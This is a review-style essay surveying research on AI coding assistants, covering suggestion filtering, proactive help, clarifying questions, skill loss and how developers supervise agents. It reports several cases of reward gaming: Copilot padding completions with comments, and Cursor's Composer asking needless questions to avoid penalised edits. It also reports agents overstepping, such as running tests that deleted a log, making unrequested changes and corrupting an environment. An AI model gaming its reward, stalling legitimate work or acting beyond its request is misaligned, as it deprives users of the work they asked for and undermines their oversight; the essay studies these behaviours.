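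They also found that a programmer's decision depends a lot on what she is doing at the time. For 1,096 suggestions, they knew from their earlier study what the participant was doing, such as writing new code or checking a suggestion. Adding this information raised the accuracy of their predictions from 61.9% to 83.6%. Ordinary usage records don't contain it, so a filter has to infer whether the programmer is looking at the suggestion.

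The whole evaluation used past sessions. GitHub later added a minimal version of the filter to Copilot, but the paper doesn't test whether anyone programmed faster with it.

### Why acceptance is a poor target

Even if acceptance is a useful signal for hiding suggestions, choosing between them by predicted acceptance can favour very short ones. Mozannar and colleagues took 164 small programming problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and had a model rank the pieces by how likely programmers were to accept them. Every piece was correct as far as it went, and the complete solution was the most useful. But when the prompt included at least one line of code, the top-ranked piece was in the shortest fifth for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token (a word or a fragment of one).

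The model preferred short suggestions because a tool can get more acceptances by offering code one line at a time. The first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than all seven lines together. The model had learned only from Copilot's own suggestions, which may have added to this preference.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar problem in Copilot itself. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, but came to think that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It therefore began to also count the accepted characters that stayed in the code. An early version of the retrained model then overcorrected by padding its completions with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for those.

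Cursor built the threshold into the training of its completion model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion then has a positive expected reward exactly when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This is Horvitz's rule with B at 0.75 and C at 0.25. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code. The new model, which C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates to September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before.

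That is an improvement for anyone who finds grey text distracting. But CDHF and the simplified Cursor reward both assume the user's decision is correct. If a programmer accepts a line with a wrong date comparison and never notices, the system records a success. In the worked example, this is equivalent to setting C below zero for a silent defect, when it should be far higher than for a suggestion she rejects at once.

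### Assistants that offer help unprompted

Researchers have also built assistants that start conversations or edit code without being asked, and have studied when programmers welcome this.

In *Need Help?* by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions unprompted, such as fixing bugs, adding features or writing missing tests. Each suggestion appeared in the chat panel as a one-sentence summary that the student could open or ignore. The assistant waited until the student had stopped typing for 5 seconds, and normally left at least 20 seconds between suggestions. It responded immediately if the program failed when the student ran it.

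Students passed 12% to 18% more test cases with the proactive assistants. They were also more likely to write their own tests. In the larger tasks, 33.3% of the programs they wrote with proactive help included tests, compared with 13.3% without it. Proactive assistants can therefore prompt people to check their code.

How often the assistant interrupted had little effect on the productivity gain but a large effect on how people felt about the assistant. Of the students who used the basic version, 90% preferred it to ordinary chat. Another version shortened the minimum gap to 5 seconds, offered five suggestions at a time instead of three, and dropped some of the guidance in its instructions. Only 47% preferred that version to chat, and several called it distracting or annoying. Students using it also seemed to open more suggestions and copy fewer, though these differences could be due to chance.

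The comparison has a serious flaw, because the ordinary chat assistant couldn't see the student's code. Part of the gain may have come from giving the model the code rather than from who started the conversation. Several students said they liked the proactive version because it could see their code.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by giving all three of its assistants the same model and instructions. Eighteen computer science students each did three Python tasks. One assistant, PromptOnly, responded only to messages and code comments. CodeGhost also acted unprompted, for instance when the student ran the program, finished a block of code, pasted several lines or did nothing for 30 seconds. It could send a message or change the code directly. Codellaborator did the same but displayed its own cursor and a label such as "Writing code...",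 and attached conversations to the lines they were about.

The proactive assistants didn't significantly reduce the time participants took to finish a task, which averaged 16 minutes 46 seconds across all three assistants. Participants spent about 19 seconds interpreting each response from the proactive assistants, compared with 34.5 seconds for PromptOnly. Pu and colleagues suggest that the help was easier to take in because it arrived when people needed it. But some responses may just have been shorter, since many unprompted messages only acknowledged that a block of code was complete. Spending less time on each response also isn't an improvement if people check it less carefully.

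Participants found the two proactive versions more disruptive. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated disruption at 1.56 with PromptOnly, 4.61 with CodeGhost and 3.78 with Codellaborator. Their awareness of what the assistant was doing fell from 6.56 with PromptOnly to 4.17 with CodeGhost and 5.44 with Codellaborator. The visible cursor may well have helped, and eight participants said it did. But the differences between the two proactive versions were not statistically significant on either scale, so the evidence that the cursor solves the problem is weak.

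Half the participants came to rely on the assistant to write the code and became observers or reviewers. One described "paying less attention to what exactly was being written". This connects the assistant's initiative to error-catching, a link the worked example left open. However, the evidence comes from interviews, and nobody measured how many errors these participants missed.

The study also compared different moments for interrupting. Participants took up 73.1% of the interventions that followed a large paste and 66.7% of those that followed a run of the program, but ignored about half of those that came after they had finished a block of code. Interrupting people who had stopped typing worked badly, because they were often thinking hard and wanted to try solving the problem first. Chen and colleagues used much shorter pauses as their main cue, and most students liked the result, perhaps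 because a one-line summary in a side panel is easier to ignore while thinking.

Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, took the question out of the laboratory. Fifteen professional developers worked on their own projects for five days in Fleet, an editor made by JetBrains, with an assistant that offered to improve the quality of their code. It could appear at three moments:

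- After a commit, developers opened 52% of its 155 offers.
- When they had given the editor's AI an unclear instruction, they opened 46% of 35.
- When they had just declined an AI edit, they opened 31% of 39 and actively dismissed 62%. One developer said that these offers felt "like advertisement".

A developer who has just committed code has finished a piece of work and may be ready to review it, while one who has just declined an edit usually already has something else in mind. The pattern agrees with the student experiments. However, developers who open an offer don't necessarily use it, and the second and third figures are based on only a few dozen cases.

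Developers also took an average of 45.4 seconds to accept or copy code in conversations the assistant started, compared with 101.4 seconds in conversations they started themselves. Kuo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. But the measure leaves out suggestions that developers never used, and the questions developers asked were probably harder than those the assistant answered unprompted. Only 27% of developers rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them, so it is uncertain whether their quick decisions were careful.

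### When should an agent stop to ask?

Once a programmer has assigned a task, the agent can no longer sensibly do nothing, so it has to ask what she meant or act on its best guess. Asking also becomes more useful, because if the guess is wrong, her answer will tell the agent what to write instead. With the earlier numbers, asking is now worth 10 − 1 = 9 minutes whatever she answers, and acting on a guess is worth that much only if p is above about 0.94. An agent should therefore ask more readily about how to do a task than about whether to offer help. But if she has gone to a meeting and the work stops until she replies, a question might take 5 minutes in total, and the threshold for acting falls to 0.69.

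In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turn this sort of calculation into a general method for agents. Their agent compares the expected improvement from an answer with the effort of giving one. Many existing systems instead use a fixed confidence threshold, which ignores that some mistakes matter much more than others.

A coding agent is much less likely to succeed when its instructions are missing information. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests with tests that a correct change must pass. They had a model rewrite the reports without certain details, such as the error message or the expected behaviour. On 700 of these incomplete versions, their agent succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% when it had the full report.

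They then had a separate model ask questions before the agent started work, while another model played the user and answered from the full report. Of 250 reports, the agent solved 22.4% without questions and 41.6% with the full report. When GPT-5 asked the questions, an average of 5.1 per report, the agent solved 35.6%. When a much smaller model they had trained to ask questions did so, the agent solved 36.8% with only 3.0 questions per report. That closed about three-quarters of the gap between working without questions and having the full report.

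Asking more questions didn't reliably help, because the user usually couldn't answer the extra ones. Someone who reports a bug can share the error output, but probably doesn't know the order in which the program's internal components run. When the researchers removed the training reward for answerable questions, success dropped to 24.4%, hardly better than not asking at all. Error details predicted success better than the other kinds of information, though the margins of uncertainty overlapped. That ranking probably reflects the bug reports in the set. For a new feature like the date filter, there may be no error to describe, and the agent needs to know the expected behaviour.

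The simulated user replies immediately, never gets impatient and has access to a correct answer. Experiments like this can therefore measure quite well how much a question helps, but they barely measure the delay and annoyance it causes. They also don't include people who only find out what they want when they see the result.

An agent must also recognise that something is missing before it can ask. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests this skill separately from asking good questions and using the answers. It found that interaction could improve performance on incomplete tasks by up to 74%, but models still had important gaps in handling missing information. In one example from *ClarEval* (2026), the request was to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting it, and in which order. CodeLlama-70B, an older model, sorted the items by their ID numbers without asking. That code could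 be wrong and still run without an error message to warn the programmer.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that even with stronger models, methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. Its own method first finds many possible questions, then keeps only those whose answers would change how the program behaves. With a limit of five questions, this method gave the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones in agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did.

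*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses the same principle outside programming. It gives agents planning problems that a computer can solve exactly, so the researchers can calculate how much each missing fact could change the best plan. Some of the facts make no difference, and a good agent shouldn't ask about them. Software rarely allows such an exact calculation. *SWE-Clar* (2026), in which agents question a simulated client before building software, instead relies on written instructions to inspect the existing code first, to ask only about decisions that affect the agent's next step, and not to assume that the client wants the new feature to behave as the old code does.

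Agents can also ask too many questions. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, partly on how real users respond to it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Composer began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward penalised it for writing bad code but not for writing none. In effect, the reward set q, the penalty for asking a question, to zero. The formula 1 − q/C then gives a threshold of 1, so an agent should act only when it is certain. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward.

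## What do programmers gain and lose when they get code through chat?

A chat assistant mostly avoids the problem of when to interrupt, because it does nothing until someone writes to it. *The Programmer's Assistant* (Ross, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that put a chat pane beside a code editor. Prospective users had worried that an assistant watching their work would distract them or criticise half-finished code, so the designers decided to "force initiative onto the user", who had to start every exchange.

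A programmer using the prototype could select some code and type a question about it. The software sent the model her message, the selected code and the conversation so far, then displayed the reply in the chat pane. It never changed the program, so she had to copy anything she wanted into it herself. As in the date-filter example, chat lets a programmer state a goal in words, get an explanation with the code, and ask follow-up questions about either. Programmers in exploration mode had already tried to converse this way with completion tools, by typing comments to the tool and later deleting them.

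The 42 people who tried the prototype expected little of it but were impressed by the range and quality of its answers. Ross and colleagues worried that users would trust it too much, so they instructed the model to sound humble and unsure. But the tone didn't depend on how likely an answer was to be right, so it couldn't help users tell good answers from bad ones.

### What people ask for and how they check it

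Early professional users often wanted advice more than code. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations of 24 software engineers, testers and managers who used ChatGPT at work for five days in 2023. In 62% of the 180 dialogues about software, participants asked for guidance, such as which data structure would suit a problem. In 32% they asked ChatGPT to produce or change something, usually code, and in 6% they tried to learn about a subject in general. Dialogues averaged 2.5 prompts for guidance, 3.1 for code and similar products, and 4.0 for learning. Someone who asks for guidance still writes the code, and so has to understand at least part of the answer. Programmers probably ask for code more often now, because the GPT-3.5 model used in the study was much worse at writing it than current models.

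These engineers often left out information the model needed. Some didn't know what to include, and others feared breaking company rules by pasting in code. When an answer didn't fit their project, they tended to say so once and then give up. Some double-checked everything, and many asked for sources, which ChatGPT couldn't reliably provide. Newcomers often tested it with questions they could already answer.

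Most chatbot conversations about code seem to end after one reply, either because users get what they need or because they give up. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) examines 587,568 conversations containing code, taken from a public chatbot service's records for April 2023 to July 2025. In 81% of them, the user sent one message, received one reply and left. The records don't show whether the code worked or whether anyone used it.

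Longer conversations didn't reliably produce better code, so asking for another revision doesn't replace checking it. Zhong and colleagues ran automatic checkers on exchanges in which the model had revised similar code over at least five replies. In Python, the share of replies that used an undefined variable rose from 23.5% to 32.8%, while errors in importing libraries fell from 48.3% to 44.6%. The most common problems in JavaScript and C++ didn't change significantly. The undefined-variable figures probably overstate real bugs, because a chat reply often contains only a fragment and the missing variable may exist in the user's own file.

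Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, studied chat inside the editor, where the assistant can read the project and often edit files. They analysed 74,998 messages that 899 developers had sent to Cursor or GitHub Copilot and later published with their code. Developers asked for something new in only 5.9% of the messages and for changes to existing code in 24.8%. In another 24.0%, they reported that something was broken, mostly by describing the symptom or pasting in the error message and leaving the assistant to find the cause. Half the sessions contained three messages or fewer.

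Only 4.0% of messages asked the assistant to check code or its results. Tang and colleagues conclude that developers are delegating diagnosis and validation. The evidence for diagnosis is good, but the logs don't record how much validation developers did themselves, such as reading a change or running the tests. The failure reports show that developers notice visible faults, as when one complained that a table didn't update until they refreshed the page. The missing day in the March report would not prompt such a complaint, and only someone who understood the date comparison would find it.

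### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help gets in the way of gaining that kind of understanding. They ran a randomised experiment at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant. The 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance programmers, used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a database.

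Participants had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks and were told to finish as fast as they could. First they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. Then they wrote a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution. All participants then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

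The quiz covered concepts, reading code and finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin left out questions about writing code, partly because programmers can easily fix syntax errors with an AI query or a web search. They were most interested in the skills a person needs to supervise machine-written code.

According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a hundred experiments. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

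The gap was largest on the debugging questions. The median participant in the AI group ran into one error, compared with three in the group without AI. Some of the errors in the second group came from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting an operation without waiting for its result. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing these mistakes. This is plausible, but they compared the types of question only after planning the main test, and they didn't vary the number of errors people ran into.

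They also watched the screen recordings and sorted participants in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
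| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The first twelve people averaged about 33%, while the other twelve averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people who had no AI. So the overall gap came from about half of the people using AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The four who kept asking for debugging help may have done so because they were already lost.

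People who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same on the quiz as people who pasted it. The first-year students who typed out inline suggestions had accepted fewer bad lines, though, so retyping may help people notice bad lines without teaching them much about how the code works.

### Understanding code one has asked for

A programmer can also lose track of her own program even when her general learning doesn't suffer. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program by hand and produced another with a chat assistant. For a third, they read only the task description. The experimenter then planted errors in all three programs, such as changing a plus to a minus, and asked participants to find them without help. Participants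 didn't know about this stage while they were programming.

Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written, 80.0% in code from the chat and 66.9% in code they had never seen. Getting code through chat therefore gave them a partial understanding of it. Chat saved about ten minutes of programming, and the later search for errors took only half a minute longer. But participants missed more errors in the chat code than in their own, and a missed error can take far more than ten minutes to deal with.

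Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the code they got through chat. That advantage would presumably fade over months. People who copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the generated lines also took longer to find each error.

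The participants didn't use the time they saved to do extra checking. The screen recordings show no obvious difference between how they checked handwritten and generated code, and ten people admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. One stopped once the tests passed, saying, "That's a problem for my future self."

Agents may widen the gap. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered questions about their own program, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a given line changed. Finally, they added features with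 only the chatbot to help.

The agent group produced more complete pages in less time but scored much lower on the questions. They did slightly better when adding features because they started from more complete code. After adjusting for that head start, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent group did worse.

Students who knew more about web programming built better pages with the chatbot. Nearly everyone built a good page with the agent, but the more knowledgeable students still understood theirs better. A teacher or employer who saw only the finished pages built with the agent would have had little way of telling which students knew more.

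How students reviewed the agent's edits may also have mattered. Seven students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while six who let changes through by sending the next request averaged 62%. But the first group also knew more beforehand, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average.

The chatbot in this experiment was deliberately unhelpful, so the result doesn't show that chat protects understanding. Shen and Tamkin's experiment also used a chat assistant, and people who let it write everything learned little. How much of the work the person does probably matters more than whether the code appears in a chat window or in the editor.

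Experienced developers can have the same problem. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten of them worked with GitHub Copilot's agents, and for eight, performance and understanding matched. Of the other two, one passed 112 of 136 tests but couldn't explain the solution, and the other passed only 31 but explained it well. Oertel and colleagues, however, cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. They also cite one by Qiao and colleagues in which 15 people performed better with Copilot but understood the existing code no better, and those who verified their work often understood more. Studies this small can easily miss a moderate effect.

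### Do programmers need to understand everything?

Programmers have always used code they don't understand. Few know how their database stores its data, and someone who needs one chart may have no reason to learn a charting library. Of the 33 people Oertel and colleagues interviewed, eleven were more comfortable giving AI tasks that were simple, unimportant or easy to verify, and were more willing to accept understanding the code less well in those cases. Seven avoided AI when they wanted to learn something or keep control of a hobby project, and another seven asked for smaller pieces of code at a time.

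This is a sensible way to divide the work, and it answers much of the worry about forgotten syntax, but it is less reassuring about checking code. Nobody has tested the function an assistant wrote a minute ago, whereas thousands of people have tested a popular database. The programmer also has to judge in advance which code she will need to understand, and Oertel and colleagues warn that this may not be obvious. The date filter, for example, looks ideal to delegate because it is small and apparently easy to verify. The AI group also did worse on the Trio quiz, even though the quiz left out the skill that people can most easily delegate.

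Another reply is that people can ask for explanations and learn while they delegate. The results for Trio partly support this, especially those of the two people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood. But in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, the six students who asked the agent for an explanation averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, compared with 65% for those who copied the assignment into their prompts. The two groups overlapped, and the difference is too small to mean anything, but there is no sign that the explanations helped. Perhaps the kind of request matters. One student opened with "First, explain the whole project", and a general explanation like that is easier to skim than the answer to a question about a line the student has just failed to understand. Neither experiment randomly assigned people to ask for explanations,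 so neither can show whether asking would help those who don't normally do it.

Students in the chatbot group may not have wanted to work the slower way in any case. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their preference for an agent on new tasks at 3.9, for the chatbot at 2.7, and for being able to switch between the two at 4.1. One student saw little reason to learn what AI could already build.

### Skill over months and years

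Shen and Tamkin tested people right after about half an hour of work, but professional skill takes months or years to develop. A programmer who needed Trio for her job would use it again, and might learn what she had missed the second or third time, or might keep delegating and never learn it. The participants had little reason to care whether they learned the library, since they were working against the clock for a flat fee and would probably never need it again. The experiment also didn't compare AI with help from people, including the mentoring that can happen in code review.

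These experiments tested programmers on an unfamiliar library or newly written code. None measured whether programmers lose skills they already have, for example, whether someone with 15 years' experience gets worse at debugging after two years of delegating it. The experiments also used models that are now well behind the best. Stronger models make fewer mistakes for programmers to catch, but if people learn by working through errors, they also get less practice.

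*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why AI's long-term effect on skill is hard to measure. Controlled experiments can test what people have learned, but only in small groups and usually over short periods. Companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people, but they show what work got done, not whether anyone became more capable by doing it. So the paper doesn't argue that AI has been shown to erode learning at scale.

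The longest study so far, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a practice and contest website that doesn't enforce any restriction on AI. It looks for a pattern in their practice records that suggests AI was replacing practice. Among most users, those with a stronger pattern improved more slowly. This wasn't true of users linked to the teams for two elite competitions. Among newer entrants who had reached one of those competitions, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern did better without AI. The paper's explanation is that strong programmers use AI to add to their practice while others use it to avoid practising, and that contests without AI select the first group. That fits the split among the people learning Trio, but the records can't establish the cause, since people who were already improving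 slowly may have turned to AI more.

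## How do developers direct and supervise coding agents?

A coding agent can work for minutes or hours after one message, so its user has to decide how much to plan before it starts, whether to watch it, and how closely to read its output.

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work, most of them daily. They found four forms of oversight: setting up controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring the run, and reviewing the result. The interviewer asked what people did before, during and after a run, so these categories partly reflect the questions. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

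In two other studies, researchers watched developers work instead of relying only on what they said they did. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, observed 19 Microsoft developers using Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to before. Sessions lasted about an hour, and most participants were new to agents. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers for 45 minutes each on tasks they chose themselves, and surveyed 99 others. Everyone in that study had at least three years' professional experience.

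### Controls set up in advance

Developers do some of their oversight before they have a task to delegate. They keep a file of standing instructions in the project, tell the agent not to use certain libraries, list things it must never delete, or confine it to a sandbox, a closed-off environment where mistakes can't spread. One of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed called the instruction file "the most important asset".

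Developers decide what to forbid based on the failures they have already met or can imagine. In the sessions that Kumar and colleagues observed, the agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that hadn't asked for a code change. One participant was reading a test log when the agent ran new tests unprompted, which deleted the log. Another had to abandon an issue after a long series of commands corrupted the project's environment.

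Everyone interviewed agreed that agents need limits, but some spent a lot of time on them while others kept the default settings. Participants mostly relied on the prompt for each task instead of standing instructions, and several felt they had little control over how the agent worked. One used an agent that another team had configured and didn't know who had chosen the model. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, only 18 of the 99 respondents mentioned standing rules, although others may have had them without saying so.

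### Joint planning

Developers plan with agents because an agent that fills the gaps in a task may fill them inconsistently. One interviewee saw an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one hours later in another part. To prevent this, developers draft a plan with the agent, question it, and sometimes write the crucial piece of code themselves. They also split the work into pieces small enough to test separately, partly to make review easier.

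In a study by Huang and colleagues, two participants had plans of at least 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at once. The typical participant asked for 1.8 steps per prompt. One participant described a feature for scoring annotations from 1 to 4, listed the three steps needed to build it, and told the agent to do only the first.

In the sessions at Microsoft, developers who split up the work succeeded more often. Those who asked the agent to solve the whole issue at once succeeded on 38% of issues, while those who broke the issue into parts and assigned them one at a time succeeded on 83%. The developers who split up the work also wrote more prompts, 11 per issue compared with 7, and were more likely to read the existing code themselves.

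The difference is large, but it may not be due to the strategy alone. Developers chose how to work, and those who could divide an issue sensibly may already have understood it better. The study covered only 33 issues, and the researchers deliberately ran no significance tests. They counted a fix as a success if the developer was satisfied with it, so a successful fix could still have an unnoticed defect. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is also far behind current ones. One of the experienced developers surveyed later in 2025 said that newer models could already handle much larger tasks than models from a few months before.

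The hardest part of planning is knowing how much to specify. One interviewee gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent given that description may write code that always stops at T, whereas an experienced developer would make the length of the stop configurable. Developers don't always know in advance which details an agent will miss, and at some point explaining them takes longer than writing the code.

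Kumar and colleagues found that people often supply expert knowledge of the project only after they see a result. Participants included it in 49% of prompts that asked for new code and 65% of those that asked for corrections. A developer might, for example, mention the end date in the date filter only when asking for a correction.

### Monitoring during the run

The two Microsoft-based studies' findings on monitoring seem to conflict. Most interviewed developers never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked usually skimmed. But in the observed sessions, participants followed the agent live for 84% of their prompts.

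The two studies disagree partly because Kumar and colleagues counted waiting for the agent as following it. Most of their participants were also trying the tool for the first time, and they were thinking aloud with a researcher present. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed regular users, and suspect that these users skipped monitoring because they delegated small tasks that finished quickly. Neither study therefore provides much evidence about how people monitor an agent that runs for hours.

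Developers who watch an agent work don't necessarily intervene. Participants in the observed sessions stopped the agent early in only 11% of prompts. They stopped it in 39% of responses with more than three actions and in 9% of the rest. One participant saw that the agent had gone wrong but let it finish, fearing that stopping it would break something. Another tried to work on the code at the same time, and the agent duplicated part of the fix.

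The interviewees avoided stepping in partly because an agent's account of what it is doing can sound confident but be wrong. Correcting an agent halfway also often failed, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Some watched for rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, instead of reading the log.

### Review afterwards

Developers talked about review more than any other form of oversight. They read diffs, run tests, try the program by hand, or ask another model to judge the result. How much they review depends on what the code is for. One interviewee read and approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues would expect an explanation in meetings, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

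In the observed sessions, participants read the diff after 67% of responses that changed code, and read the agent's explanation after 31%. They rejected only about 10% of changes. More often they kept an imperfect change and asked for improvements, and 52% of their requests for code were to refine something the agent had already written. Interviewees found this tiring because the agent may alter other parts of the code while fixing one, so the developer has to review everything again after each round. They also found the agent's code harder to read than their own, and one spent quite some time working out how to change a font size.

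Developers take shortcuts when they have this much to read. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe people who checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it, treated passing tests as proof of correct code, or skimmed summaries for anything odd. Some trusted the agent more when they knew less. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Another gained confidence when two different agents gave similar answers. That is better evidence than ten suggestions from one model, but different agents can still use the same model or make the same mistake.

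Huang and colleagues' observations fit this pattern. Nine of their 13 participants carefully reviewed every change, and all nine were working within their own field. Three others, working outside theirs, let the agent lead the implementation and didn't necessarily read its code. They supervised it in other ways, such as testing the program's behaviour and refusing to install software packages that the agent proposed. But people will catch fewer mistakes this way if the program looks right when it runs, as the date filter does.

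### Vibe coding

In February 2025 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for programming without reviewing the code, where the idea is to "forget that the code even exists". *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) quotes him as saying that he accepted every change, no longer read diffs, and pasted error messages back to the agent without comment.

People soon began using the term more loosely. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review that drew on 239 sources for its definition, distinguishes six meanings. Some developers use the term for any work with agents, even if they inspect and edit the code. In the narrower sense, closer to Karpathy's, vibe coding means describing the software one wants and judging it by running it, while reading little or none of the code.

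People who say they are vibe coding often still read some of the code. Sarkar and Drosos analysed about eight and a half hours of video in which programmers built four projects while thinking aloud. The programmers typically wrote a prompt, scanned the code, tried the program, and then either wrote another prompt or edited the code by hand. They used their expertise to decide what to look at and when to take over. But they all knew how to program and were performing for an audience, so the videos provide little evidence about people who can't read code.

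Sarkar and Drosos also noticed that the AI's early choices can shape later work, an effect they call context momentum. In another video, a user building an exchange-rate app asked for historical rates, and the AI added a control for choosing a single date. The user had wanted a range but found this good enough. When the user later asked for a range of dates elsewhere in the app, the new code still fetched only one date, probably because it followed the earlier code. The single-date design had become hard to change, even though nobody had deliberately chosen it for the whole app.

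People without programming experience have more trouble when something breaks. Huang and colleagues describe a livestream study by Chou and colleagues in which one user pasted in 31 consecutive error messages as prompts. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who practised vibe coding, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. The groups had similar opinions of the quality of AI-generated code, including its limitations. But about 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never checked it were non-developers. The less experienced groups also relied more on prompting again when something failed. So warning non-developers that generated code may be faulty will probably not help much, since they mostly know this already and lack a way to act on it.

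Huang and colleagues conclude that professionals "don't vibe". This is fair for production software, but three of their 13 participants came fairly close to vibing on unfamiliar tasks, and all 12 survey respondents who mentioned prototypes or small projects thought agents were suited to that work. The same professional may read every line of code on one task and none on another.

### Approving less and interrupting more

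Anthropic runs Claude Code, so it has records of far more people. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each step. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

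Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic found that 35% of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to obtain a password or other access, and 11% to get approval for an action. In the terms of Feng and colleagues, then, Claude treated the user as a consultant about twice as often as an approver. Anthropic adds that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

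Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, makes a good case against approving every action. He argues that people get tired of confirming, and that asking them to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe. Inside Anthropic, people intervened 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

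The figures could equally mean that people supervise less as they grow used to the tool. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. An interruption is a sign that the user was paying attention, but a turn without one could mean that she saw nothing wrong or that she wasn't watching. On Anthropic's public API, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic explains that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which is true but offers little reassurance that complex tasks are well supervised.

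Choosing between these readings requires knowing what share of the agent's mistakes people catch. The interruption rate doesn't measure this, because people also interrupt for other reasons. In Anthropic's data, only 32% of interruptions were to provide missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10 turns out of 100 and the user interrupts in nine. If her reasons were similar, only about three of the nine interruptions would correct the agent. She could still catch the other mistakes at review, which these figures don't cover.

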